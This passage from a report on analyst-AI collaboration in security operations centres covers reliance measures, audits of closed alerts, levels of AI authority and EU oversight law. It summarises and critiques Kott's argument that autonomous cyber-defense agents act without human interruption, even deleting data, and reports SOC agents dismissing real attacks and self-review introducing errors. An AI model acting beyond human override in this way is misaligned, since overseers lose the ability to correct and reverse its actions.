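Without her first judgments, the team could overestimate both how well she uses good advice and how often the AI misled her. She ended up agreeing with 130 of the AI's 160 right verdicts, or 81%, but she already had the right answer in 120 of those cases. She also ended up agreeing with 25 wrong verdicts, but the AI misled her in only five of those cases. She would have been wrong anyway in the other 20.

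Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI misjudged half the reviews. People who saw only its verdict had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. Highlighting the words behind the verdict raised relative AI reliance to 39% without significantly changing relative self-reliance.

A team needs both numbers because making people more willing to follow the AI can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people accepted more good advice when explanations gave examples than when they highlighted features. But people who saw examples kept fewer of their own right answers than people who saw no explanation. A single combined score can hide this problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the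 overall score by two to four percentage points, but people corrected the AI's mistakes no more often (37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without).

A SOC should also calculate the measures separately for attacks and harmless items, because missed attacks and false alarms do different amounts of harm. It needs another way to find attacks that both the analyst and the AI missed, since neither measure includes them.

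Asking analysts for two judgments on every alert would be slow, so a SOC could instead hide the AI's verdict on a random share of alerts and compare the results, as Bono did in Microsoft's phishing trial. The trial deliberately gave some attacks a false all-clear. Analysts who worked without the AI recognized 83% of these attacks, and analysts who saw the all-clear recognized 54%. If the all-clear never helped anyone recognize an attack, then about 65% of those who would have been right without it were still right after seeing it (54 ÷ 83). This method can estimate relative self-reliance for a group but not for any one analyst.

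### Closed alerts have no known outcome

All of these calculations require knowing which alerts were attacks. When an analyst reopens an alert that the AI cleared, she investigates it, so the team has a good chance of learning whether she was right. When she dismisses a warning, the investigation usually ends, so the team learns much less about whether the dismissal was right. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review.

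The missing outcomes also make the whole system look better than it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 emails, the AI flagged 96 of 120 attacks, and analysts using the resolve-benign rule confirmed about 84 of those. The SOC would record the other 36 attacks as harmless emails. Because the AI flagged every recorded attack, its recall would appear to be 100%. Its true recall is 80%, and the AI and analysts together catch only about 70% of attacks.

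Agreement between the analyst and the AI doesn't prove that a closed alert was harmless, because both may have relied on the same poor evidence. Tsegai and colleagues tested five ways of organizing an AI agent's investigation. When the agents' searches found no records of surrounding activity, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the alerts from real attacks. An analyst who repeated such a search would also find nothing and might agree that the alert was harmless.

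### How mistaken closures become training labels

AI filters commonly learn from analysts' past decisions, according to Ndichu and colleagues, who warn that labels from tired analysts may contain the biases developers hope to remove. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one such system, AACT, which imitates analysts' actions to close harmless alerts automatically.

Suppose analysts saw 100 real attacks and closed 12 of them as harmless. A system that copied the analysts perfectly would escalate the other 88, and developers who used the analysts' decisions as labels would measure its recall as 100%. If it also escalated one of the 12, they would count that as a false alarm. Once in use, the system would close similar attacks before any analyst saw them, and those closures could become labels for the next version.

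*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system that learns in this way from a large company's SOC. The system repeatedly rewrites an AI agent's instructions and accepts a version only if the agent escalates every training alert that analysts had escalated. On later alerts, recall stayed at 100% for three of four alert types and fell to 81% for the fourth. But the labels are the analysts' everyday decisions, which Chen and colleagues say reflect the company's own priorities and risk tolerance, not a universal truth. A recall of 100% therefore means that the agent escalated everything the analysts had escalated, though both may have missed some attacks.

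The system also relearns from the most recent decisions when its performance drops. This is useful because an address that once indicated a threat may need no attention after the company has blocked it. But the system also learns any new mistakes in those decisions. Ndichu and colleagues warn that this kind of feedback could suppress more and more alerts, or create blind spots that attackers control.

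A SOC could at least keep doubtful closures out of the training data. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) proposes this for memory forensics, the search for traces of malware in a computer's memory. If a sample labeled harmless contains a standard sign of attack, developers should not use it as an example of harmless activity. They should not relabel it as an attack either, because legitimate security software can produce the same signs.

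### Finding the attacks among closed alerts

A SOC has four main ways to find out what it closed by mistake.

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Re-examining a random sample of closed alerts | The share of closures that were wrong | Needs a large sample when missed attacks are rare |
| Planting test cases | How often people and the AI recognize known attacks | Test attacks may be easier than the ones a SOC really misses |
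| Blind second review | Alerts on which two reviewers disagree | Both reviewers may make the same mistake |
| Later incident findings | Particular attacks that the team missed | Covers only attacks that somebody discovered |

Random re-examination is the best starting point because it is the only one of the four that can estimate how many attacks a SOC is really missing. The sample has to be large enough, though. In the phishing example, the AI cleared 880 emails, of which 24 were attacks. A random audit of 100 would find 2.7 attacks on average, and the chance of finding none is

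(856/880) × (855/879) × … × (757/781) ≈ 5%.

Each fraction is the chance that the next email is harmless, given that all the earlier ones were. A clean audit would therefore be fairly good evidence that the AI had missed fewer than 24 attacks. It would be weak evidence that the AI had missed fewer than 10, because if the AI had missed 10, an audit of that size would still find none of them about 30% of the time.

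Rarer attacks need much larger audits. In this report's first example, 10 attacks were hidden among 9,712 all-clears. An audit of 100 all-clears would miss all 10 attacks about 90% of the time, and the SOC would have to re-examine roughly 2,500 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Chen and colleagues propose checking a sample of automatically closed alerts and retraining the agent as soon as the check finds a missed threat. That rule is sensible, but with a small sample it could take a long time to trigger any retraining.

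These figures assume that the auditor recognizes every attack. If she recognizes only 83%, as unaided analysts did in the phishing trial, the chance of a clean audit in the 880-email example rises from 5% to about 9%. Even Tier 2 analysts, who are more experienced, detect only 85–90% of real attacks and correctly dismiss only 70–80% of false alarms, according to *SIR-Bench* (2026). Auditors therefore need to investigate more deeply than in ordinary triage, for example by asking the account's owner or examining the computer.

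A SOC can save effort by sampling the riskier closures more heavily, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards. For example, if it audits half of the warnings that analysts dismissed and 5% of the AI's all-clears, each attack found among the dismissed warnings represents about two, and each attack found among the all-clears represents about 20.

Planted cases are better for measuring reliance, because the SOC knows the right answer and can choose when the AI will be wrong. But an easy test can be misleading. Tsegai and colleagues tested their agents on a recording of a simulated attack, in which 225 of the 1,247 alerts were attack alerts. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a system that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms.

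A team also needs many planted cases to judge an individual analyst. If an analyst catches about half of 20 planted attacks, her true catch rate could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower.

In a blind second review, the reviewer sees neither the AI's verdict nor the first analyst's decision. A disagreement means the alert deserves a full investigation. The second reviewer could be another AI system, but asking an agent to check its own work may do harm. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, one agent that reviewed its own decisions corrected 16 errors but made 79 correct decisions wrong. Another corrected 25 errors and introduced 132. A separate AI judge corrected 31 and introduced none. That judge saw the proposed decision and another agent's objections to it, so the result is evidence for separate review but not for blind review.

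Later incident findings can prove that a particular closure was wrong but, like famous breaches, they can't provide an error rate. They are most useful for tracing which analyst decisions, AI verdicts and exclusions let an attacker through.

### Measuring judges' overrides with missing outcomes

Bail judges face a similar problem. A judge who releases a defendant before trial can find out whether the defendant misses a court date or gets arrested again, but if she detains the defendant, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released.

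In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around this problem using 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large US city. An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

The researchers compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Using the same share matters because a judge who predicts risk just as the algorithm does may still override it if she prefers to release more people.

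The comparison requires the misconduct rate among everyone the algorithm would have released, including people whom judges detained. The researchers estimated it using the court's rotating shifts, which assigned judges to cases almost at random. Different judges saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. In an invented example, judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct in 14% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 16%. Extending that trend in a straight line to a judge who releases everyone gives 18%. The estimate is fairly reliable when many judges already release nearly everyone with low scores, because the line then extends only a short way beyond the data.

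On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. Yet the better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, much like the two invented teams.

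Without the near-random assignment, the study could have shown almost none of this. When Angelova and colleagues used only best-case and worst-case assumptions about detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. Even with their method, the estimates were generally too imprecise to assess individual judges reliably.

A SOC usually lacks the conditions that made the study possible:

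- SOCs often send harder alerts to more senior analysts, so analysts' results are not comparable. A SOC could fix this by assigning similar alerts at random within a shift.
- The law gives bail judges one measurable aim, which is to release most defendants while limiting misconduct. A SOC has to weigh missed attacks against interrupted work and analysts' time, and the harm varies from one alert to the next.
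- Many judges released nearly all low-risk defendants. The equivalent in a SOC would be an analyst who fully investigated nearly every low-risk alert, and few have time for that.
- Courts record missed hearings and new arrests. A missed attack may stay hidden for months or never come to light.

A random audit makes up for much of this. It reveals outcomes for a representative sample of closed alerts, however strict or lenient the analysts are, so the SOC does not need to extrapolate.

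### What an override record must contain

These checks work only if the SOC saves the right information when the analyst decides. It also needs to save the same information when analysts accept the AI's verdict. Otherwise, it can count overrides but can't calculate what share of the AI's mistakes analysts caught.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The evidence available at the time, including searches that failed or found nothing | A reviewer can judge the decision without hindsight |
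| The AI's verdict, confidence score, explanation and version | The SOC can count the AI's own errors and notice changes after an update |
| The analyst's first judgment, and whether she had already seen the AI's verdict | The SOC can calculate both reliance measures |
| The evidence and explanations she opened | A reviewer can see what she checked before deciding |
| Her final decision, her reason and any action or exclusion that followed | A reviewer can test the reason and find standing rules based on a mistake |
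| How she confirmed that a closed alert was harmless, or a note that nobody did | Developers can keep unverified closures out of training data |
| How the SOC assigned the alert, and its chance of selection for an audit | The SOC can compare analysts fairly and weight the audit results |
| The alert's true status, if anyone establishes it later, with the date and the evidence | The SOC can count right and wrong overrides |

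The security literature supports some of these fields. Rajhans recommends logging which explanations an analyst viewed before acting, and Ndichu and colleagues call for audit logs that nobody can alter and decision records that investigators can read. Tsegai and colleagues built agents that write to a ledger where entries can be added but not changed. A SOC should likewise add later findings without overwriting the original entry.

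## Who should have the last word when analyst and AI disagree?

A person should usually have the last word, but the AI system should often act first, because an analyst can undo a mistaken containment more easily than a spreading infection. How much the system should do on its own depends on which machine is affected, how fast the attack is moving and how often the system is right. Most of the evidence comes from arguments and simulations. A NATO exercise tested an autonomous agent with real teams but did not compare ways of dividing authority.

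### Four levels of authority

An AI system that detects an attack can have one of four levels of authority:

- *Advises*: an analyst decides and acts.
- *Acts after approval*: the system prepares a response and waits for an analyst to approve it.
- *Acts unless vetoed*: the system announces a response and carries it out after a delay if nobody objects.
- *Acts and reports*: the system responds at once, and analysts can reverse the action afterwards.

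Requiring an analyst's approval differs from allowing a veto mainly in what happens when nobody answers. At Ireland's health service, nobody read the antivirus alerts for five days. A tool that needed approval would have waited, while one that acted unless vetoed would have gone ahead.

Suppose an AI system sees signs of ransomware on the accountant's laptop, and the same signs on a hospital server that holds medication records.

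| Authority | Accountant's laptop | Hospital server |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Malware can spread until an analyst reads the alert and isolates the laptop | Malware can spread, but staff can prepare paper records before losing the server |
| Acts after approval | Quick, if somebody is on duty | An analyst can call the wards first, if somebody is on duty |
| Acts unless vetoed | The delay helps the malware and protects little | Staff have a few minutes to object or prepare |
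| Acts and reports | A mistake costs the accountant perhaps a morning's work | A mistake could interrupt treatment before anyone knows why |

If p is the probability that the ransomware is real, and the analyst would judge the case correctly after looking, the system should isolate the machine first when

p × (damage done while waiting) > (1 − p) × (cost of isolating a healthy machine).

Suppose, using invented figures, that real ransomware on the laptop would do 20 units of damage if the system waited, and that isolating a healthy laptop would do 1 unit. The system should then isolate the laptop whenever p, the probability that the alert is real, is above 1/21, or about 5%. If the figures for the server are 100 and 900, the threshold is 90%. An alert that is 80% likely to be real would therefore justify isolating the laptop at once, but not the server.

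A milder response can change the answer. If the system could block the server's connections to other servers while leaving the wards connected, a mistake might do only 50 units of harm. The threshold would fall to 33%, provided the partial block stopped the ransomware from spreading. On these figures, the system should isolate the laptop and report the action. It should apply the partial block to the server at once and ask for approval before isolating the server completely.

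Greater precision would also justify more automatic action. Microsoft's stated 99% precision for containment would exceed even the 90% threshold. But a detector that is right 99% of the time across all customers may be less reliable on unusual hospital software.

### Would human intervention make things worse?

The strongest case against human intervention comes from research on software that defends the machine it runs on. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) describes an agent that detects malware, plans a response, carries it out and repairs the damage, usually without human involvement. The idea came from a NATO research project that ran from 2016 to 2020.

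Kott gives three reasons for this autonomy. There are too few security experts to watch every vehicle, robot and industrial machine. Malware may cut or fake a machine's communications with a remote center. And an attack on a moving car may require a response within seconds.

Kott thinks that letting a person intervene as a safeguard is "unlikely to produce positive outcomes" and compares the cyber-defense agent to a self-driving car. When a pedestrian steps into the road, a passenger who has hardly driven since buying the car will probably do worse than its software. Kott expects human intervention to do even less well in cyber-defense, because people designed roads and cars for human drivers, whereas network events are too many and too fast for human attention.

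People would still control the agent in other ways. Designers would set its goals and rules and test it before use. Supervisors would watch its behavior and adjust its goals and limits, but would not interrupt it during a response. Kott accepts that the agent might disable important software or delete data, and weighs that risk against the losses from doing nothing. In exceptional cases, the agent might have to contact a human controller or switch to a fail-safe mode.

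This argument is convincing for a vehicle with no working communications and no security expert on board, but weaker for a SOC, where analysts can usually still reach the machine. Releasing a server twenty minutes after the agent isolated it is also very different from grabbing the steering wheel. And the analyst may have information the agent lacks, for example that the "ransomware" is a new backup program that encrypts files.

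*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings et al., 2023) reports a 2022 test of a prototype agent in Tallinn. Six teams defended networks, each with a simulated local power grid, while trying to stop the other teams from meeting their objectives. The researchers gave the agent to three teams chosen at random, then compared the teams' own reports and how long their systems stayed running. They concluded that the prototype's automated responses and its interactions with operators needed more work.

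A trial of six teams could detect only a very large benefit. Even if all three teams with the agent had outperformed all three without it, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. The trial also couldn't test Kott's claim about intervention, because that would require giving every team the agent and letting only some of them overrule it.

### How many approvals can people handle?

Ndichu and colleagues are more cautious in their 2026 survey, concluding that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous AI decisions in security-critical SOC operations. They argue that analysts contribute accountability, knowledge of context and the ability to recognize threats unlike those in the AI's training data. Only a small share of the survey's 87 core studies tested a system in a working SOC, and most of the rest relied on public datasets or simulations.

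This is a good reason not to give a system unlimited authority over a hospital's servers. But it doesn't show that autonomy fails, and many of the studies predate the AI agents available in late 2026. There is also little field evidence that human approval prevents mistakes.

Requiring approval for everything also has drawbacks. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* that too much human control creates bottlenecks, while too little lets mistakes and new threats go unnoticed.

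*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) simulates a SOC that receives an average of 400 alerts an hour, with each analyst able to spend 48 minutes of each hour on them. Even at one minute per alert, the SOC would need nine analysts on duty day and night to approve every decision.

But few alerts call for a disruptive response. If one in a thousand led to a request to isolate an important server, the same SOC would have about ten requests a day, which people could handle. The volume of alerts is therefore a reason not to require human approval for every action, but it is not a reason to skip approval for the few that could do serious harm.

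Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September 2026 in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. Their speed strengthens the case for automatic containment, because a fast attack can do more damage while a SOC waits for an analyst. But the agency also said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of these attacks, so a SOC could reduce the danger without giving AI more authority.

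### Tying autonomy to trust and risk

Mohsin and colleagues propose a formula for how much autonomy a system should have:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here A is autonomy, C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is trust in the system, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much complexity and risk matter. Trust is a weighted sum of the system's explainability, past performance and certainty.

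The result corresponds to one of five levels, from fully manual work (Level 0) to almost no human oversight (Level 4). At Level 2, for example, the system can start isolating an infected computer but waits for an analyst before isolating a critical server. At Level 3, it isolates computers by itself and involves analysts only in unusual cases.

The formula can contradict these examples. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and trust is 0.8. If complexity and risk are both 0.2 for the laptop, autonomy is 0.96, which is Level 4. If complexity is 0.6 and risk is 1 for the hospital server, autonomy is 0.84, which falls between Levels 3 and 4. The system could then isolate the server without approval, even though the risk is at its maximum.

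The formula gives stranger results at the extremes. It sets autonomy to 1 whenever trust is complete, however great the risk. With no trust, autonomy for isolating the laptop is still 0.8, so a system that nobody trusts could do it without an analyst's approval. The formula also leaves out how fast the attack is moving and whether anyone can reverse the action. A SOC would do better to set a limit for each kind of action and let a good record raise the system's authority only up to that limit.

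Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, in *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, use roles instead of a formula. An "assistant" only gives advice, an "auto-pilot" carries out scripted actions, a "companion" reasons alongside the analyst, and an "operator" makes and carries out decisions within limits. They note that the right level of autonomy can change between phases of one task. For example, a system might collect evidence from the hospital server by itself but need approval to disconnect it. They have not yet tested the proposal.

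### Handing unfamiliar cases to a person

Another approach is to decide case by case. *A2C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2024) describes a framework with three modes: automated, augmented and collaborative. A program called a rejector first scores how closely an alert resembles the AI's training data. If the score is above a threshold, the AI classifies the alert automatically. Otherwise, an expert gets the alert with the AI's probabilities and other context. An expert who can't decide can investigate further with an AI assistant.

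The researchers tested this with simulated experts on a 1999 dataset of network attacks. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

| Mode | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Automated, familiar attack types only | 99% |
| Automated, all attack types | 33% |
| With handover to an expert | up to 35% |
| With joint investigation, assumed to succeed half the time | up to 66% |
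| With joint investigation, assumed always to succeed | up to 96% |

The AI did badly on unfamiliar attacks because it had to assign each one to a type it could already recognize. Handing them to a simulated expert barely helped, because the expert didn't recognize most of them either. About 107,000 records belonged to types that neither could recognize, compared with about 5,000 of types that only the expert could. A handover is useful only if the person has knowledge or evidence that the AI lacks.

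The improvement from joint investigation is very little evidence that it works, because the researchers chose its success rate themselves. They also had GPT-4 play both the analyst and the assistant. The best pairs scored six out of seven on unfamiliar attacks, but advising caution earned half a point, and there was only one example of each attack type.

Yaich and colleagues criticize a related paper on the same three modes for not explaining when to switch between them. The version by Tariq and colleagues does give a rule for handing a case to the expert, but lets the expert decide when to start a joint investigation.

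### Learning when to hand over

The A2C rejector asks only whether an alert looks familiar. Learning to defer goes further by training a model to decide when a person should take over. In general terms, the AI should hand over a case when

expected cost of the AI's decision > expected cost of the analyst's decision + cost of the analyst's time.

An unfamiliar alert may therefore stay with the AI if an analyst would do no better. The last term, the penalty for handing over, also changes during the day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats it as variable because experts have limited capacity. In a SOC, the AI might hand over a doubtful alert on a quiet night but keep it when analysts are busy. An attacker might exploit that by flooding the analysts with doubtful alerts.

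Jalalvand and colleagues applied learning to defer to a simulated SOC. An AI system first gives each alert a priority, from normal (harmless) to critical. A second model then either accepts that priority or passes the alert to an analyst. It earns or loses points for passing an alert on, depending on the analyst's answer, and gets no points for accepting a priority. The last column below is a new calculation from these points and ignores any effect on later decisions.

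| Analyst's answer | Points for handing over | Hand over if the chance of this error is above |
|---|---|---|
| AI was wrong, alert is critical | +9 | 36% |
| AI was wrong, alert is high priority | +7 | 42% |
| AI was wrong, alert is medium priority | +5 | 50% |
| AI was wrong, alert is low priority | +3 | 63% |
| AI was wrong, alert is normal | +1 | 83% |
| AI was right | −5 | – |

For example, if an alert is either critical or what the AI called it, the model scores higher by handing it to an analyst only if the chance that it is critical is above 5/14, or 36%. That threshold is high for a serious attack. If missing one were ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the threshold would be 9%. Jalalvand and colleagues note that a SOC can change the point values.

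The simulation covered 12 weeks of alerts from each of two public datasets. The comparison was a fixed rule that accepted a priority if at least three of four classifiers agreed on it, and otherwise handed over the alert.

| Accuracy on critical alerts | AI alone | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 dataset | 84.1% | 86.4% | 97.7% |
| CICIDS2017 dataset | 62.4% | 60.0% | 100% |

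The learned rule also handed over 37% fewer alerts than the comparison methods on the first dataset. But its perfect score on the second dataset covers only the 63% of critical alerts that the model had time to process. The rest kept the AI's original priority, which was right about 62% of the time. The learned rule's accuracy across all critical alerts in that dataset was therefore about 86%, well above the 62% for the AI alone.

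The simulated analyst always gave the dataset's correct answer, so real analysts would produce smaller gains. On the first dataset, the researchers also excluded normal alerts from the deferral model because the AI had classified them all correctly, which a working SOC couldn't know in advance.

Analysts' mistakes could also spread. The system stores each analyst's answer and applies it to later alerts with the same features, overriding the AI if necessary. One mistaken dismissal could then work like an exclusion. The deferral model wouldn't detect the mistake, because it learns only from the alerts it sends to analysts. A SOC could reduce both problems by sending analysts a random sample of the alerts that the model would otherwise keep or match to an old answer.

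### Procedures for a live disagreement

Rules for assigning cases don't settle what to do when the analyst and the AI have both judged an alert and disagree. A SOC can bring in a second reviewer, set a time limit, keep the affected machine contained during the investigation, or restrict any exclusion that follows. Only the second reviewer is supported by experiments that compared it with an alternative, and those experiments were outside security.

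In the study by Berger and colleagues described earlier, having a second person break ties was more accurate overall than giving one person the AI's advice, but it let through more of the AI's mistakes. A SOC might reserve the second reviewer for disputes over important machines, since another review takes time. The first analyst should also write down their reason for disagreeing with the AI. Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming*, propose that analysts give reasons when they refute an AI agent's wrong answers, so that the agent can learn. Checking the reasons first would be safer, because the analyst may be the one who is wrong.

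A time limit prevents a dispute from leaving an attacker free to continue. The SOC has to decide in advance what happens when time runs out, and the hospital's clinical staff should help choose the default action for a server they depend on. An attacker could try to trigger that action, as Ullrich warned about automatic shutdowns. To limit the damage, a SOC could cap the number of accounts or servers the system may cut off before a person has to approve more.

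Reversible containment gives the team time to find out whether the analyst or the AI is right. If the AI flags a hospital server as infected and the analyst disagrees, a partial block can stay in place while somebody checks. Deleting files or wiping the server should wait, because either could destroy evidence and be hard to undo. Someone whose own account the system cannot disable must be able to lift the block. Microsoft and other vendors already sell reversible containment, but published comparisons with waiting for approval seem to be lacking.

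Once an analyst has released a machine from isolation, the system should not isolate it again on the same evidence, or the two could keep reversing each other. The system should still be able to act on new evidence, because the analyst may have been mistaken. An attacker who has stolen an analyst's account could also release machines, so requiring a second person's approval to release a critical server would be sensible.

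If the analyst's decision stands, the SOC may want an exclusion so that the same dispute doesn't recur. The exclusion should cover one version of a file and one behavior on named machines, not every program from the same company. It should also expire. In the 3CX case, customers began discussing the warnings on March 22, and security companies confirmed the attack on March 29. A three-day exclusion written on March 22 would have lapsed on March 25 and forced a second look. The analyst might simply have renewed it, though, and no experiment has measured how often expiry dates lead analysts to catch mistakes.

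### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) gives people the last word over AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as appropriate, decide not to use them or "disregard, override or reverse" their output. Overseers must also be able to stop the systems safely and remain aware of automation bias.

The article does not generally require a person to approve each action beforehand. A high-risk system that acts first and reports afterwards could therefore comply if people can oversee it effectively and reverse its actions. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most such cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

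Most SOC tools probably fall outside Article 14. The Act's high-risk uses include safety components of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. A system that only isolates infected computers at a power company would therefore not be high-risk on this ground. A system that also shut down equipment to prevent physical accidents could still qualify, because its purpose would not be solely cybersecurity. A security tool could also be high-risk if an employer used it to monitor and evaluate employees' behavior.

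The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment agreed in May 2026 moved that date to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. For now, even a SOC whose tools count as high-risk has to decide for itself who can overrule them.
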